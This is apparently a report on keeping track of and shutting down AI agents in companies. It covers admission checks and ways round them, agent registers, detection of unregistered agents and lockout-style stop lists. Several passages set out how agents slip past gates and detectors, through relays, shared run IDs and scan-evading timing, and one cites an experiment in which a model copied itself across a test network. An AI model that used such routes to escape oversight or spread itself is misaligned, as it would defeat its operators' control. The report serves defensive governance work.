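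iximiuz Labs recommends allowing requests unless the operator can prove that the checker is more reliable than what it guards. Kubernetes (2022) suggests a compromise, which is to refuse requests when a critical checker fails and allow them when a less important one does.

If an agent can do real damage, it is better to refuse to start it when the checker fails. A late batch of invoices does little harm, but if agents could start without being checked, an intruder could overload the checker and then start whatever they liked. The company should apply the rule only to pods that run agents, so that a fault in the agent registry doesn't take down its website.

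#### Who is exempt

A checker that runs on the cluster it guards can block its own recovery. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a checker that accepts only pods with a certain label, which its own pods lack. When the machine running the checker fails, Kubernetes tries to move the checker's pods to another machine, but the checker rejects them. Two checkers that inspect each other's pods can also block each other's recovery if both go down together.

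Kubernetes therefore advises operators not to run the check in the checker's own namespace (a named section of the cluster) or in kube-system, the namespace for the cluster's own components. An unregistered agent could run in either, so the company should tightly restrict who can create pods there. Exempting pods by label is riskier, because any user can add the label to skip the check.

A machine in the cluster can also start a static pod from its own files. The API server gets only a copy of the pod's record, and changing the copy does not affect the pod. Someone who can write to that machine's disk may therefore be able to start an agent that the check cannot stop.

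An administrator with enough rights can delete the rule. Kubernetes' *Admission Policies That Can't Be Deleted* (2026) explains that ordinary rules cannot protect themselves, and that a new or restored cluster accepts requests for a while before its rules are active. Version 1.36 can load rules from files on disk before the server accepts its first request, and nobody can delete these rules through the server. The feature is at an early test stage and off by default, according to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*. Rules on disk also cannot consult other objects in the cluster, so a rule could require a pod to have a run ID but would need an outside checker to confirm that the ID was genuine.

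### Ways round the gates

The easiest way for an employee to avoid registration is to use an outside supplier, by renting a machine with a credit card or paying for a private model subscription. The company's gates can't block these tasks because the requests never pass through them. Old keys to the company's own systems can also let tasks run unregistered. Before relying on a credential gate, the company has to cancel every key that works without a run ID, so it still has to find all of those keys.

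An agent may not need a provider if it runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns of agents that copy themselves. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials. Anthropic had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the experiment shows that a model can set itself up on new hardware, but not that it could defeat real security. No registry could stop such an agent from running. Registration gates would only limit what it could get from registered companies, and the paper acknowledges that the benefit depends on what share of agents are registered.

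A run's registration can also contain a false description. A developer in a hurry might copy the invoice agent's registration details for a different agent that needs the same access. The signature on the run ID proves that the registry issued it, but not that the description is true. It helps to check the description against other evidence, for example by comparing the declared model with the one the gateway actually calls.

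One registration can also cover many tasks. If a coordinator shares its ID with 50 subagents, every call passes the gates, but the registry lists only one run. Tying the ID to a key makes casual sharing harder, though the coordinator could still forward the subagents' requests as its own. An ID that makes far more calls than usual warrants a closer look. A department can create a similar problem by registering a single "general assistant" and using it for everything, because the technician then cannot stop one job without stopping them all.

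Finally, some exceptions are meant to be temporary. The Kubernetes manual includes an example in which users with a special "breakglass" permission skip a check, and a company needs something like this for when the registry fails during an emergency. The trouble is that people rarely remember to withdraw exceptions afterwards. The number in force at a typical moment is:

exceptions in force = exceptions granted per month × average months until withdrawal

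A company that grants two exceptions to the registration requirement each month, and takes six months to withdraw each one, has about 12 in force at any time. If each expired after a day, there would usually be none. Each exception also needs its own registry entry, because the runs that use it will have no run IDs.

### The cost of refusing to start things

The automatic check adds almost no delay. According to the Kubernetes project, a checker should typically respond in milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds each, the checks on all the invoice agent's runs would take about 18 minutes a year.

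Waiting for a person to approve a new agent takes much longer, and registration can do harm when it requires this. Gartner warns that restrictions on agents push employees towards unapproved tools, and the same applies to any rule that makes the approved route slow.

Suppose a company has 100 agents and registration is voluntary. Owners have registered 60, and a search of the company's cloud accounts and logs could find another 35, so five are hidden. The company then makes registration compulsory, with a two-week wait for approval. Owners register 85 agents and move the other 15 to private laptops and subscriptions, where the search cannot find them. The share of agents registered has risen from 60% to 85%, but the number of hidden agents has tripled. The company might be worse off in an emergency, depending on what those 15 agents can reach.

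It can reduce this risk by making registration easier than avoiding it. The registry could issue most agents an ID automatically, given only a name and an owner, and require human approval only for those that handle payments, personal data or other agents' permissions. A new gate could at first log unregistered runs without refusing them. Kubernetes recommends a similarly gradual start for checkers that change requests, running them first in a test namespace and letting requests through if the checker fails.

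### What governments register

Blycha and colleagues point out that companies must already be registered before they can trade, and cars before they can use public roads. Registering a car helps to identify someone who can answer for an accident, but it does not prevent accidents. Most proposals for registering AI also aim to identify who is answerable, which is a different aim from listing what has to be switched off.

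#### New York's register of developers

New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and companies must register by the day the law takes effect. The requirement applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An ordinary business that buys an AI application does not have to register as a developer.

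The law forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating such a model in New York without a current disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses and main owners, and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change. The law does not require a list of models, data centres or runs, although the state office in charge may request further information.

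The state enforces this register through penalties rather than a technical control. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. Other penalties under the law reach $3 million. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

Governor Kathy Hochul is also considering a requirement for emergency off-switches, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The register would give the state somebody to call in an emergency, but that person would need the company's own list to know what to switch off.

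#### The EU's register of products

In the European Union, the provider of a high-risk AI system must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market or into service. The requirement applies to listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment. It also covers systems in those areas that the provider has judged not to be high-risk, according to Blycha and colleagues. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

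An entry describes a product, so if 1,000 companies each run 50 copies of a recruitment agent, the provider's one entry covers all 50,000. Blycha and colleagues add that the database does not connect a system's behaviour to its entry, and that most agents probably fall outside the list of uses. The invoice agent would almost certainly fall outside it too.

#### Estonia's proposed agent code

Estonia's first plan was more ambitious. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reported in June that agents would get digital identities with limited powers. An agent might be allowed to view data but not make payments, or to spend only up to a set amount.

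By October the government had narrowed the plan. A person would register an extra "agent code", and a central database would show on whose behalf an agent was acting. At first, only private individuals could register, with one agent each, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. Even the narrower plan could help with the problem of agents borrowing people's logins, because a government system's log could show whether a person or their agent had acted.

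Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections to the bill and called it dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration achieves nothing unless the agent can also prove its identity as securely as a person with an Estonian ID card can. If people gave all their powers to a less secure agent, the whole system would become less secure.

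Users can also easily avoid registering an agent by proving their own identity when it needs access. ERR News describes a user whose agent already deals with the tax office and manages his bank accounts, while he occasionally enters a code in Smart-ID, an app for proving identity. Unless government systems can recognise such an agent, it can operate without an agent code.

Estonia's IT industry association objected that the bill left unclear who is liable when an agent submits a person's data to the state. No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline, though the Government Office had. The government still planned to send it to parliament in early November, according to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*.

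#### Proposals modelled on companies

Legal scholars have suggested stricter registration rules. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents that take economically significant actions to act through a registered legal entity, an "A-corp", and to present its credentials in each deal. The businesses they deal with would have to check the credentials. Those that failed to might share liability for any harm, and unregistered agents might lose access to banks and payment services.

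This puts the duty to check on businesses that want to avoid liability, which is a better incentive than a small fine. But people acting for themselves would not need these credentials, so an unregistered agent could pose as a person, and many websites could not tell the difference.

Kevin Werbach's proposal, which Blycha and colleagues summarise, relies more on rewards. Its basic level of registration gives an agent a unique identifier. The next level records the agent's function, deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. The highest level adds a bond, which is money set aside in case of harm.

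Blycha and colleagues promote their own design, which would register every agent that does anything consequential, link it to a responsible person, and check its authority before each important act. Subagents would have entries under the agent that created them. Blycha and colleagues want registration to begin when an agent is created, because a later entry cannot show who authorised the agent's earlier acts. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the economic effect of such a register.

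| Register | Status | What an entry describes | Does it list running instances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Portal open, law in force from January 2027 | A developer | No |
| EU database | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | A product and its provider | No |
| Estonia's agent code | Draft | A person's link to one agent | No |
| A-corps, in *How to Count AIs* | Proposal | A legal entity | No |
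| Werbach's tiers | Proposal | An agent and its deployer | No |
| Blycha and colleagues' registry | Proposal | An agent, with its subagents below it | Partly, since an entry may outlast a run |

A state register of runs would reveal a great deal about each business and would be hard to maintain, since a single agent can add thousands of entries a year. Governments would do better to require companies to keep their own. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency moved towards this in October 2025 with guidance that, according to *AI Identity*, requires organisations to maintain a trusted registry of agents and authenticate them with short-lived tokens, and forbids one agent to pass its powers to another without explicit permission. A company that issues a separate token for each run and records when each one expires already has much of the list the technician needs.

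## Checking the list against bills, network records and usage

A registry that issues an ID to every run can't show whether anything is running without one. To find out, the company needs records kept for another reason. For example, its model provider counts the tokens (pieces of text a model reads and writes) that each customer uses so that it can send a bill, and that count includes tokens used by unregistered agents.

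### Starting from the evidence

ACCA, a professional body for accountants, teaches that auditors should test whether a ledger is complete by starting from the underlying documents and checking that each one appears in the ledger. Starting from the ledger and looking for the documents shows only that the recorded transactions happened. Similarly, an auditor who picks machines from the asset register and finds each one in the factory has confirmed only that those machines exist. To look for missing entries, she has to pick machines in the factory and look them up in the register.

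The technician checked her nine listed parts by starting from the list and looking for evidence of each one. To test whether the registry was complete, she would start from the accounting system's log, take the request the test key made on Thursday morning, and look for that key in the registry.

Even professionals make the mistake of testing whether a list is complete by sampling from the list itself, because that is the most convenient place to take a sample. ACCA lists sales tests with samples taken from ledger reports among the common faults in its reviews of auditors, and suggests using sales orders or till rolls instead. A company makes the same mistake if it tries to prove that its agent inventory is complete by inviting an auditor to pick any 50 entries.

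Auditors also look for assets recorded in the wrong account. ACCA recommends reading the repairs and maintenance account for purchases that belong in the asset register. For agents, the equivalent is to read expense claims, where a private model subscription might appear under "research tools".

### What each record leaves out

| Evidence | What to look up in the registry | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
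| Model provider's invoice | The account and its total usage | Private subscriptions, local models, and agents inside software from other suppliers |
| Model usage by key | Every key with any usage | The same, plus agents that share a registered agent's key |
| Network and DNS logs | Every machine that contacts a model provider | Laptops on other networks, local models, and providers reached through a relay |
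| Endpoint sensors (monitoring software on laptops and servers) | Every program that uses a model | Machines without the sensor, agents on a supplier's servers, and perhaps very short runs |
| Power or GPU use | Every busy GPU | Agents that use a hosted model, and small jobs on a busy machine |

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why a network log may not identify an agent, even though most agents have to contact a model over the internet. The connection is encrypted and often goes through a content-delivery network, whose servers also carry traffic for unrelated websites. The log does not show which program opened the connection. Users can also send most agents' traffic through a relay, which has its own web address, by changing one setting.

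An agent with a local model may make no outside connections, but if the model runs on a company server, GPU records may show it. Invoices and GPU records can each reveal some agents that the other misses, though neither covers a model that an employee or a supplier pays for. All of these checks assume that nobody has altered the records.

### A gap of 0.6 billion tokens

Suppose the provider's invoice for September shows 9.2 billion tokens, and the company's registered runs account for 8.6 billion. The gap is 0.6 billion tokens, or 6.5% of the invoiced total.

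Unregistered agents could explain a gap between the provider's bill and the company's logs, but so could ordinary errors. The provider may charge for a failed request that the harness never logged, or its billing month may end at midnight in another time zone. The company should work out how large these errors usually are before it starts looking for unregistered agents.

Suppose the small agent on the finance laptop uses 1.5 million tokens a month, which the company pays for. That is 0.016% of the bill, and the unexplained part of the bill is large enough to include 400 such agents. Even if the company could explain 99% of the bill, the remaining 92 million tokens could still include 61 of them. The company can use the invoice to find a large unregistered workload, but it could miss a small agent like this one, which needs very few tokens to enter a wrong payment.

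A gap of zero is not conclusive either. If unregistered agents use 0.3 billion tokens and the registry overstates registered agents' usage by the same amount, the totals will still agree.

Usage by key is much more informative. If the laptop agent has its own key, the technician only has to notice that a key missing from the registry has been used, rather than spot 1.5 million tokens among 9.2 billion. If the agent shares a key with registered agents that normally use 20 million tokens a month, it adds 7.5% to that key's usage. She might notice this if usage is steady, but probably not if it varies by 20% from month to month.

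### Estimating what is on neither list

Checking bills, network records and usage data against the registry finds only the unregistered agents that appear in that evidence. Capture–recapture can estimate how many agents appear in neither the registry nor the evidence. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If 80% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 80% of the fish in the lake.

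Suppose a company's registry holds 400 agents, its network evidence shows 300, and 240 are in both. The registry contains 240 of the 300 agents in the network evidence, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the company's agents, the total is 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500. With M for the first list, C for the second and R for the overlap:

estimated total = M × C ÷ R = 400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different agents, so about 40 are on neither.

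Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*, used this method to estimate how many internet addresses were in use. They preferred a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects a bias in the simple formula:

estimated total = (M + 1)(C + 1) ÷ (R + 1) − 1 = 401 × 301 ÷ 241 − 1 ≈ 499.8

standard error = √[(M + 1)(C + 1)(M − R)(C − R) ÷ ((R + 1)²(R + 2))] ≈ 9

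That gives a 95% interval of roughly 482 to 518 agents, with 22 to 58 on neither list. The interval accounts only for chance, and it is correct only if several assumptions hold that usually fail for agents.

#### Matching and timing

The company has to recognise when two entries describe the same agent. If 20 of the agents on both lists have different names in each, it will count an overlap of only 220, and the estimate will rise to 545. Registry entries for agents that no longer exist also raise the estimate. If there are 40 of them, the correct calculation is 360 × 300 ÷ 240, or 450. Both lists should also cover the same period, since an agent that started after the network log ended will look like one the log missed.

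#### Agents that neither list can contain

The formula assumes that every agent has some chance of appearing on each list. Suppose the company has another 100 agents on employees' own laptops, using private subscriptions and home internet connections. Nobody registers them, and the company's network never carries their traffic. The true total is now 600, but the counts are still 400, 300 and 240, so the estimate remains 500 with a standard error of 9. The registry covers 67% of the agents, but the calculation still gives 80%. As Zander and colleagues explain, the method estimates only the population of items that have some chance of being sampled.

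#### Agents that are harder to find

Agents that are merely difficult to find also make the estimate too low, if the same agents tend to be missing from both lists. Suppose the company splits its agents into those built by the IT department and those built by other staff:

| | Registry | Network | Both | Estimated total | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by IT | 320 | 240 | 220 | 349 | 9 |
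| Built by other staff | 80 | 60 | 20 | 240 | 120 |
| The two estimates added | 400 | 300 | 240 | 589 | 129 |
| All agents in one calculation | 400 | 300 | 240 | 500 | 40 |

The counts are the same as before, but the estimate of hidden agents has more than tripled. Nearly all the hidden agents belong to other staff, so the company also learns where to search. It should always try such a split, although it can split the agents only by what it knows about them.

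#### Lists that feed each other

The two lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one does not affect an agent's chance of being on the other. Automatic registration breaks this assumption. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a demonstration in which software from the security company CrowdStrike discovered an engineer's agent and registered it without human help.

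If the company in the example registered all its discoveries this way, the registry would gain 60 agents and contain all 300 from the network evidence. The formula would then give a total of 460 × 300 ÷ 300 = 460, implying that no agents are missing. The new entries are useful, but 40 agents would still be on neither list. The company should therefore record how each entry reached the registry and leave those added automatically out of the estimate.

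Human habits can have the same effect. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, gives the example of a workplace death. If the police and the labour inspectors know about it, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard too, so the same deaths reach several registers and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate comes out too high when cases on one list are less likely to appear on another, as could happen if the security team stopped monitoring agents once they were registered.

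A third list can help to measure such links, but the estimated total can still depend heavily on the choice of model. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied treatment, arrest and probation records of 192,551 people in England with drug problems. These services refer people to one another. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have led to the 927,000 estimate, which experts considered infeasible. Jones and colleagues recommend working out how the sources are connected before choosing a model. A company can do this fairly easily by asking who adds entries to each list.

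#### How well the method has worked

Zander and colleagues had seven sources, including scans of the internet and the logs of a gaming platform. Together these showed 714 million addresses in use, and a more complex version of the method estimated the true number at 950 million to 1.09 billion. To check the method, they took each source in turn and used the others to estimate how many addresses appeared only in that source. The two-list formula was right for one source and too low for the other six, though always closer than the raw count. The more complex version was right for five and nearly right for a sixth.

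Zander's group later estimated 1.2 billion addresses for 2014. In *Beyond Counting* (2016), Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues counted 1.2 billion in the 2015 logs of a large content-delivery network. The agreement is encouraging, but those logs were incomplete too. Of the addresses found by scans or logs in October 2015, about 8% appeared only in the scans and over 40% only in the logs.

For a company with clean, well-matched lists, the estimate of 500 is therefore best read as a minimum. It is still useful, because a company that knows of 460 agents and estimates 500 has good reason to keep searching.

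### Samples and planted agents

A company with millions of log entries can check a sample. Suppose the technician draws 300 items of evidence at random and traces every one to a registered agent. If 1% of all the items came from unregistered agents, the chance of drawing none of them would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the share is at most about 1%. *Missing data as data* gives the general rule, which it credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand:

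upper limit when a sample of n contains no cases = 3 ÷ n

To lower the limit to 0.1%, she would have to check 3,000 items. Finding one unregistered item among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to whatever she sampled. If she draws log entries, an agent that makes 10,000 requests is 1,000 times as likely to come up as one that makes ten, so a clean sample is weak evidence about agents that make few requests. She should first group the entries by key or by machine and then draw from the groups. Even then, a 1% limit allows for five missed agents out of 500, and she can't draw an agent that left no evidence.

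Planting test agents can help estimate how many agents the searches miss. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) credits Mills with developing this technique in 1972 to estimate the number of errors in a computer program. For example, a colleague might secretly plant 20 harmless agents, and a search might find 16 of them along with 40 real unregistered agents. The search found 80% of the planted agents, so if it also found 80% of the real ones, there are 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 real unregistered agents, and ten are still hidden. With only 20 planted agents, the true detection rate could be from about 56% to 94%, which puts the total number of real unregistered agents between about 42 and 71.

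The planted agents have to be as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to plant errors that are simple to define, according to the same paper, and this may be why the technique has worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones. If a colleague starts 20 copies of a well-known coding agent on office laptops, the test will overstate how well the search finds real agents. A better test would include an agent that runs for one minute a week, one that uses a local model, one that uses an employee's login, and one that reaches its model through a relay.

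For stopping systems, it is more useful to know which planted agents the search missed than what percentage it found. If all four missed agents used local models, the company knows it needs a better way to find agents that use them. The colleague should also give each planted agent an expiry date so that none are forgotten and left running after the test.

### The company with 18,000 agents

In August 2026, a Fortune 500 customer of CrowdStrike switched on agent discovery and found 18,000 agents on its endpoints, according to Columbus. The customer had approved 300. CrowdStrike's president opened a conference speech with this case, and it has become a popular example of how little companies know about their agents.

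The comparison means much less if the two numbers count different things. The 18,000 included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro, coding tools that a company may install on thousands of laptops. If 6,000 developers each have three such tools, that makes 18,000 installations. But CrowdStrike (2026) explains that its customers can permit agents by type, so one approval of Claude Code could cover every copy in the company. Columbus does not explain what the 300 approvals covered, and CrowdStrike would not tell him how many of the remaining 17,700 agents were shadow AI.

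CrowdStrike's other figures show how much the choice of unit matters. Across all its customers, it has detected more than 1,800 different AI applications but nearly 160 million installed instances of them, an average of almost 90,000 per application. It has also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing unnamed outside research. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees. Either this customer was very unusual for a Fortune 500 company or the two figures are based on different definitions of an agent.

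It is also unclear whether all 18,000 were running. Columbus describes them as active, but CrowdStrike (2026) advertises an inventory of "every running and dormant agent". A dormant copy of Cursor on a laptop matters less in an emergency than a running one.

Two smaller cases come from CrowdStrike's consulting service. One customer had 150 agents in its inventory, but the consultants found more than 500. Another had not approved any development with agents, but the consultants found over 70 active ones. The second case is more convincing, because a company that has approved nothing has a gap however the agents are counted. All three cases come from a company that sells this kind of search, so it has a reason to publicise the largest gaps.

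The most useful missing number is how many of the 300 approved agents CrowdStrike's software found. The customer already knew about those agents, so it could use them to test the software. If the software found 290 of those on machines it covers, the customer could trust it to find most similar agents, but if it found only 150, there could be many more than 18,000 agents.

### What discovery products claim

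Several companies sell products that combine different kinds of evidence. This is sensible because each kind has different gaps, but some claims go further than the methods can support.

Astrix Security inventories AI agents in four ways, according to Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents*. Its product connects to the platforms on which companies build agents, watches the accounts and keys that agents use, and reads data from endpoint and network sensors. Customers can also add their own connections for home-made or unusual services. This last method seems least likely to help with services that nobody remembers, because somebody has to know about a service before connecting it, although the report includes the claim that "No agent or service falls outside the inventory."

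Astrix takes some of its endpoint data from CrowdStrike's sensors. If a customer had both products, many agents would be on both lists only because Astrix had copied them from CrowdStrike, so the overlap would not be a sound basis for a capture–recapture estimate.

Dataiku claims that its product finds every agent a company runs, whichever platform it was built on. Help Net Security reports that the product connects to a set of named platforms, including those of AWS, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, and accepts OpenTelemetry data from custom systems. That could give a company a much better list than any single platform can. The invoice agent would be on the list only if a developer had set it up to send traces, and the agent on the finance laptop almost certainly would not be.

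None of these announcements gives a detection rate or describes an outside test. The closest is an experiment by Canale and Soulis, who built a free detector for Windows computers and tested it themselves. The detector looks for programs that both contact a known AI service and run commands, and it checks settings, installed software and past activity. They ran 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary programs on one workstation, and repeated the test five times.

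The detector found every agent in most runs. It raised no false alarms over what Canale and Soulis call behavioural twins, which are programs that act exactly like an agent but contact a service unrelated to AI. Two simpler rules, based only on connections and commands, flagged every twin. This matters on a developer's computer, where installing an ordinary software package can look much like an agent at work.

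Timing was a bigger problem. When a provider uses a shared content-delivery network, the detector can identify the provider only while the computer stores the name it looked up, for one to five minutes. About one scan in three detected an agent that ran on and off. Hourly scans would almost certainly detect such an agent within a day if they were independent, but an agent that always runs at half past the hour could escape every scan on the hour. The detector also missed very short-lived agents, unknown relays, and agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows.

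Canale and Soulis consider their test too small to rank detectors, and it did not include the commercial products. A company considering one can learn more from a trial. Before signing the contract, it can plant 20 of its own agents, including some like those the Windows detector missed, and compare the product's list with its own.

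## Writing and testing a stop list for one system: what lockout/tagout teaches

To know what to switch off at 16:00, the technician needs the invoice agent's stop list, which lists everything that has to be off. She can't get this from an estimate of how many agents the company has missed. Factories have used such lists for decades because a machine that starts during a repair can kill the person working on it.

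Lockout/tagout is the practice of cutting a machine off from every source of energy, and securing it in that state, before anyone services it. Workers put a padlock on each switch or valve (lockout) or, if it cannot take a lock, a warning tag (tagout). In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required this in manufacturing and many other industries since 1990. The text of the rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, is in OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019).

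### The procedure on a metal press

Take a press with an electric motor, a compressed-air cylinder and a heavy upper die, the part that comes down on the metal. The employer must first write a procedure for this press, covering how to shut it down, isolate it, secure it and test it. A trained worker then goes through six steps in order:

1. Before switching anything off, the worker learns which kinds of energy the press uses, how much of each, and how to control them.
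2. The worker stops the press in the normal way, taking care that the stop itself does not create a new danger.
3. The worker opens the main electrical switch and closes the air valve. The stop button does not count as isolation, because it only signals to the controls, while an open switch physically breaks the circuit.
4. The worker puts a lock on the switch and another on the valve, each marked with the worker's name. Employees who rely on tags instead must learn that tags can give a "false sense of security".
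5. The locks have no effect on energy already inside the press, so the worker lets the air out of the cylinder and lowers or props up the die. If pressure could build up again, the worker has to keep checking until the job is finished.
6. The worker verifies that the press is dead. OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, a model form for employers, suggests checking that nobody is in the way, pressing the start button, and then returning the control to "off".

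Normally, only the person who put on a lock may remove it. When several people work on the press, each adds a personal lock, so nobody can start it until they have all finished. If they need to restore power briefly to test a part, they clear the area first and repeat the shutdown afterwards. At least once a year, a trained employee who does not use the procedure must inspect how others follow it.

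### When one energy source is enough

One employer with more than 3,000 energy sources at a single site asked OSHA (1994) whether every machine needed its own written procedure. OSHA replied that employers must document their procedures, with some exceptions. OSHA's *Energy Control Procedures* lists eight conditions for the main exception. The machine must have a single, easily identified energy source, store no dangerous energy, and be completely de-energized when the worker locks out that source with one lock. Only that worker may control the lock, and the job must not endanger anyone else. The exception does not apply if the employer has had an accident in which a machine unexpectedly started during servicing.

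A worker who cuts off a machine's only energy source has no others to forget, but a machine with two sources can look dead while one is still live. If a worker without a list remembers each source 95% of the time, independently of the others, they will remember all three on the press 86% of the time (0.95^3). A technician with the same memory would remember all twelve parts of the invoice agent only 54% of the time (0.95^12).

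The invoice agent needs a stop list because it has three triggers and two keys. A script could reasonably go without one if an employee starts it by hand and it has one login, no schedule and no saved work.

Under OSHA's instructions to its inspectors, one procedure can also cover several machines if it identifies them at least by type and location. A company with 50 similar agents could therefore write one stop list and attach each agent's name and location.

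### Accidents with a missed source

OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), which introduced the rule, describes several deaths of the kind it was meant to prevent. One worker was clearing paper from a shut-down waste shredder while the conveyor feeding it was still running. He fell onto the conveyor, which pulled him into the machine. Two other men began repairing a machine ten minutes after its power went off. Its flywheel was still turning and threw a metal bar, which killed a colleague on a ladder. Another man was working inside an asphalt mixer when somebody dusting the control room bumped a switch. The mixer's door closed on his head because nobody had shut off the compressed air that moved it.

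The technician who killed only the coordinator made the same mistake as the people who left the conveyor running.

OSHA also reports a 1980 Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of 833 workers hurt while servicing equipment. Two were injured after a lockout. In one case the lock was on the wrong power line. In the other, somebody had spliced a second power line into the wiring beyond the lock. A procedure written before the splice would have left that line out, and a worker who followed it correctly could still have been hurt.

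These cases are unusual, however. In the same survey, 78% of the injured workers had not turned the equipment off. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) reviewed OSHA's summaries of 592 fatal incidents between 1984 and 1997. In 58.8% of them, workers had definitely not attempted a lockout. An attempted lockout failed because of human error in 5.2% and mechanical failure in 1.2%. Most of the remaining summaries were unclear about what had happened.

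In factories, then, failing to use the list appears to be a bigger problem than having an incomplete one. Accident reports cannot settle this, because they leave out jobs that ended safely, including those where somebody missed an energy source and was lucky.

### Whether the rule saved lives

In 1989 OSHA forecast that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths, 28,400 injuries causing lost workdays and 31,900 less serious injuries each year. On a later page, OSHA estimates that compliance prevents 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year. The death figure is so close to the forecast that it probably isn't based on data collected after the rule took effect.

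The same page cites a United Auto Workers study that attributed 20% of deaths at work among the union's members (83 of 414 between 1973 and 1995) to poor control of hazardous energy. This indicates the size of the problem, but the total combines years before and after the rule, so we can't use it to tell whether the rule helped.

OSHA reviewed the rule about a decade after introducing it. According to EHS Today's *Groups*, OSHA credited the rule with reducing deaths from unexpected starts by 20% to 55% in car and steel plants. Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy*, point out that the car industry's data began only after the rule did. The steel data gave these deaths only as a share of all deaths, and that share can fall because other deaths rise.

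Bulzacchelli and colleagues' own study compared death rates from 1980 to 2001. Machinery deaths in manufacturing hardly changed in the 1980s and then fell by 4.59% a year from 1990. Over the same period they fell by 4.53% a year in construction, which the rule does not cover, so the rule may not explain the decline in manufacturing. After adjusting for changes in the economy and the workforce, the study estimated that the rule had added 0.05 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, or about seven a year. The 95% interval, converted in the same way, runs from roughly 20 fewer deaths a year to 35 more. OSHA's forecast implied 64 to 113 fewer deaths a year.

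The study had to count all machinery deaths because death records do not identify lockout failures, and it had only an estimated 50% to 80% chance of detecting the expected effect. According to the study, the result does not show that lockout itself fails. Some employers already used lockout before 1990, and others may have ignored the rule.

Many employers still break the lockout rule. OSHA recorded 2,562 lockout violations in the year to September 2025, the fourth-highest total for any of its standards, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025*. J. J. Keller's *Top 5 LOTO violations and how to avoid them* (2026) reports that employers most often broke the requirement to write and use a procedure for their machines. These totals depend on where inspectors go, so they don't measure what share of factories comply. But they suggest that a company shouldn't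 expect a policy alone to produce stop lists.

### The invoice agent's stop list

The company can write the invoice agent's list in the same order as the factory procedure:

| Step | What the technician does | How she checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Tells the finance department and saves a copy of the process table | Compares the running processes with this list |
| Shut down | Stops the coordinator and its three subagents through whatever program supervises them | Lists the processes again after the longest restart delay |
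| Isolate | Turns off every job in the service account's schedule, deletes the mailbox subscription, withdraws access to the mailbox, and disables the service account and all its keys | Looks up each item at the service that holds it |
| Lock | Makes her own approval a condition of switching anything back on | Asks a colleague to re-enable the account, which should fail |
| Clear stored work | Has the retry removed from the queue, sets the agent's notes aside, and waits an hour for old login tokens to expire | Looks for anything new in the queue |
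| Verify | Sends a test invoice, then leaves the machine on until after 02:00 | Looks for new processes, login attempts and calls to the model |
| Close | Shuts down the machine and labels its disk | Records the time, the results and her name |

Killing the coordinator is like pressing the stop button, because a trigger or supervisor can start a new one. Disabling the service account is closer to opening the main switch, because the accounting system enforces it.

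A tag would be a note in the registry not to restart the agent. That is better than nothing, but a colleague in a hurry may not read it. With a lock, the software blocks the restart. The accountant correcting the wrong payments and the developer repairing the agent should each have a lock too, so that the agent stays off until they and the technician have all finished. If the technician's shift ends before then, she should hand her lock to a named colleague.

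Timers and queued messages are like compressed air in a machine, because they remain after the shutdown. Work can also build up again while the agent is off. Suppliers keep sending invoices, so after three working days the mailbox may hold 60 batches. Somebody has to decide what to do with them before the agent restarts, or it may start by processing them all at once.

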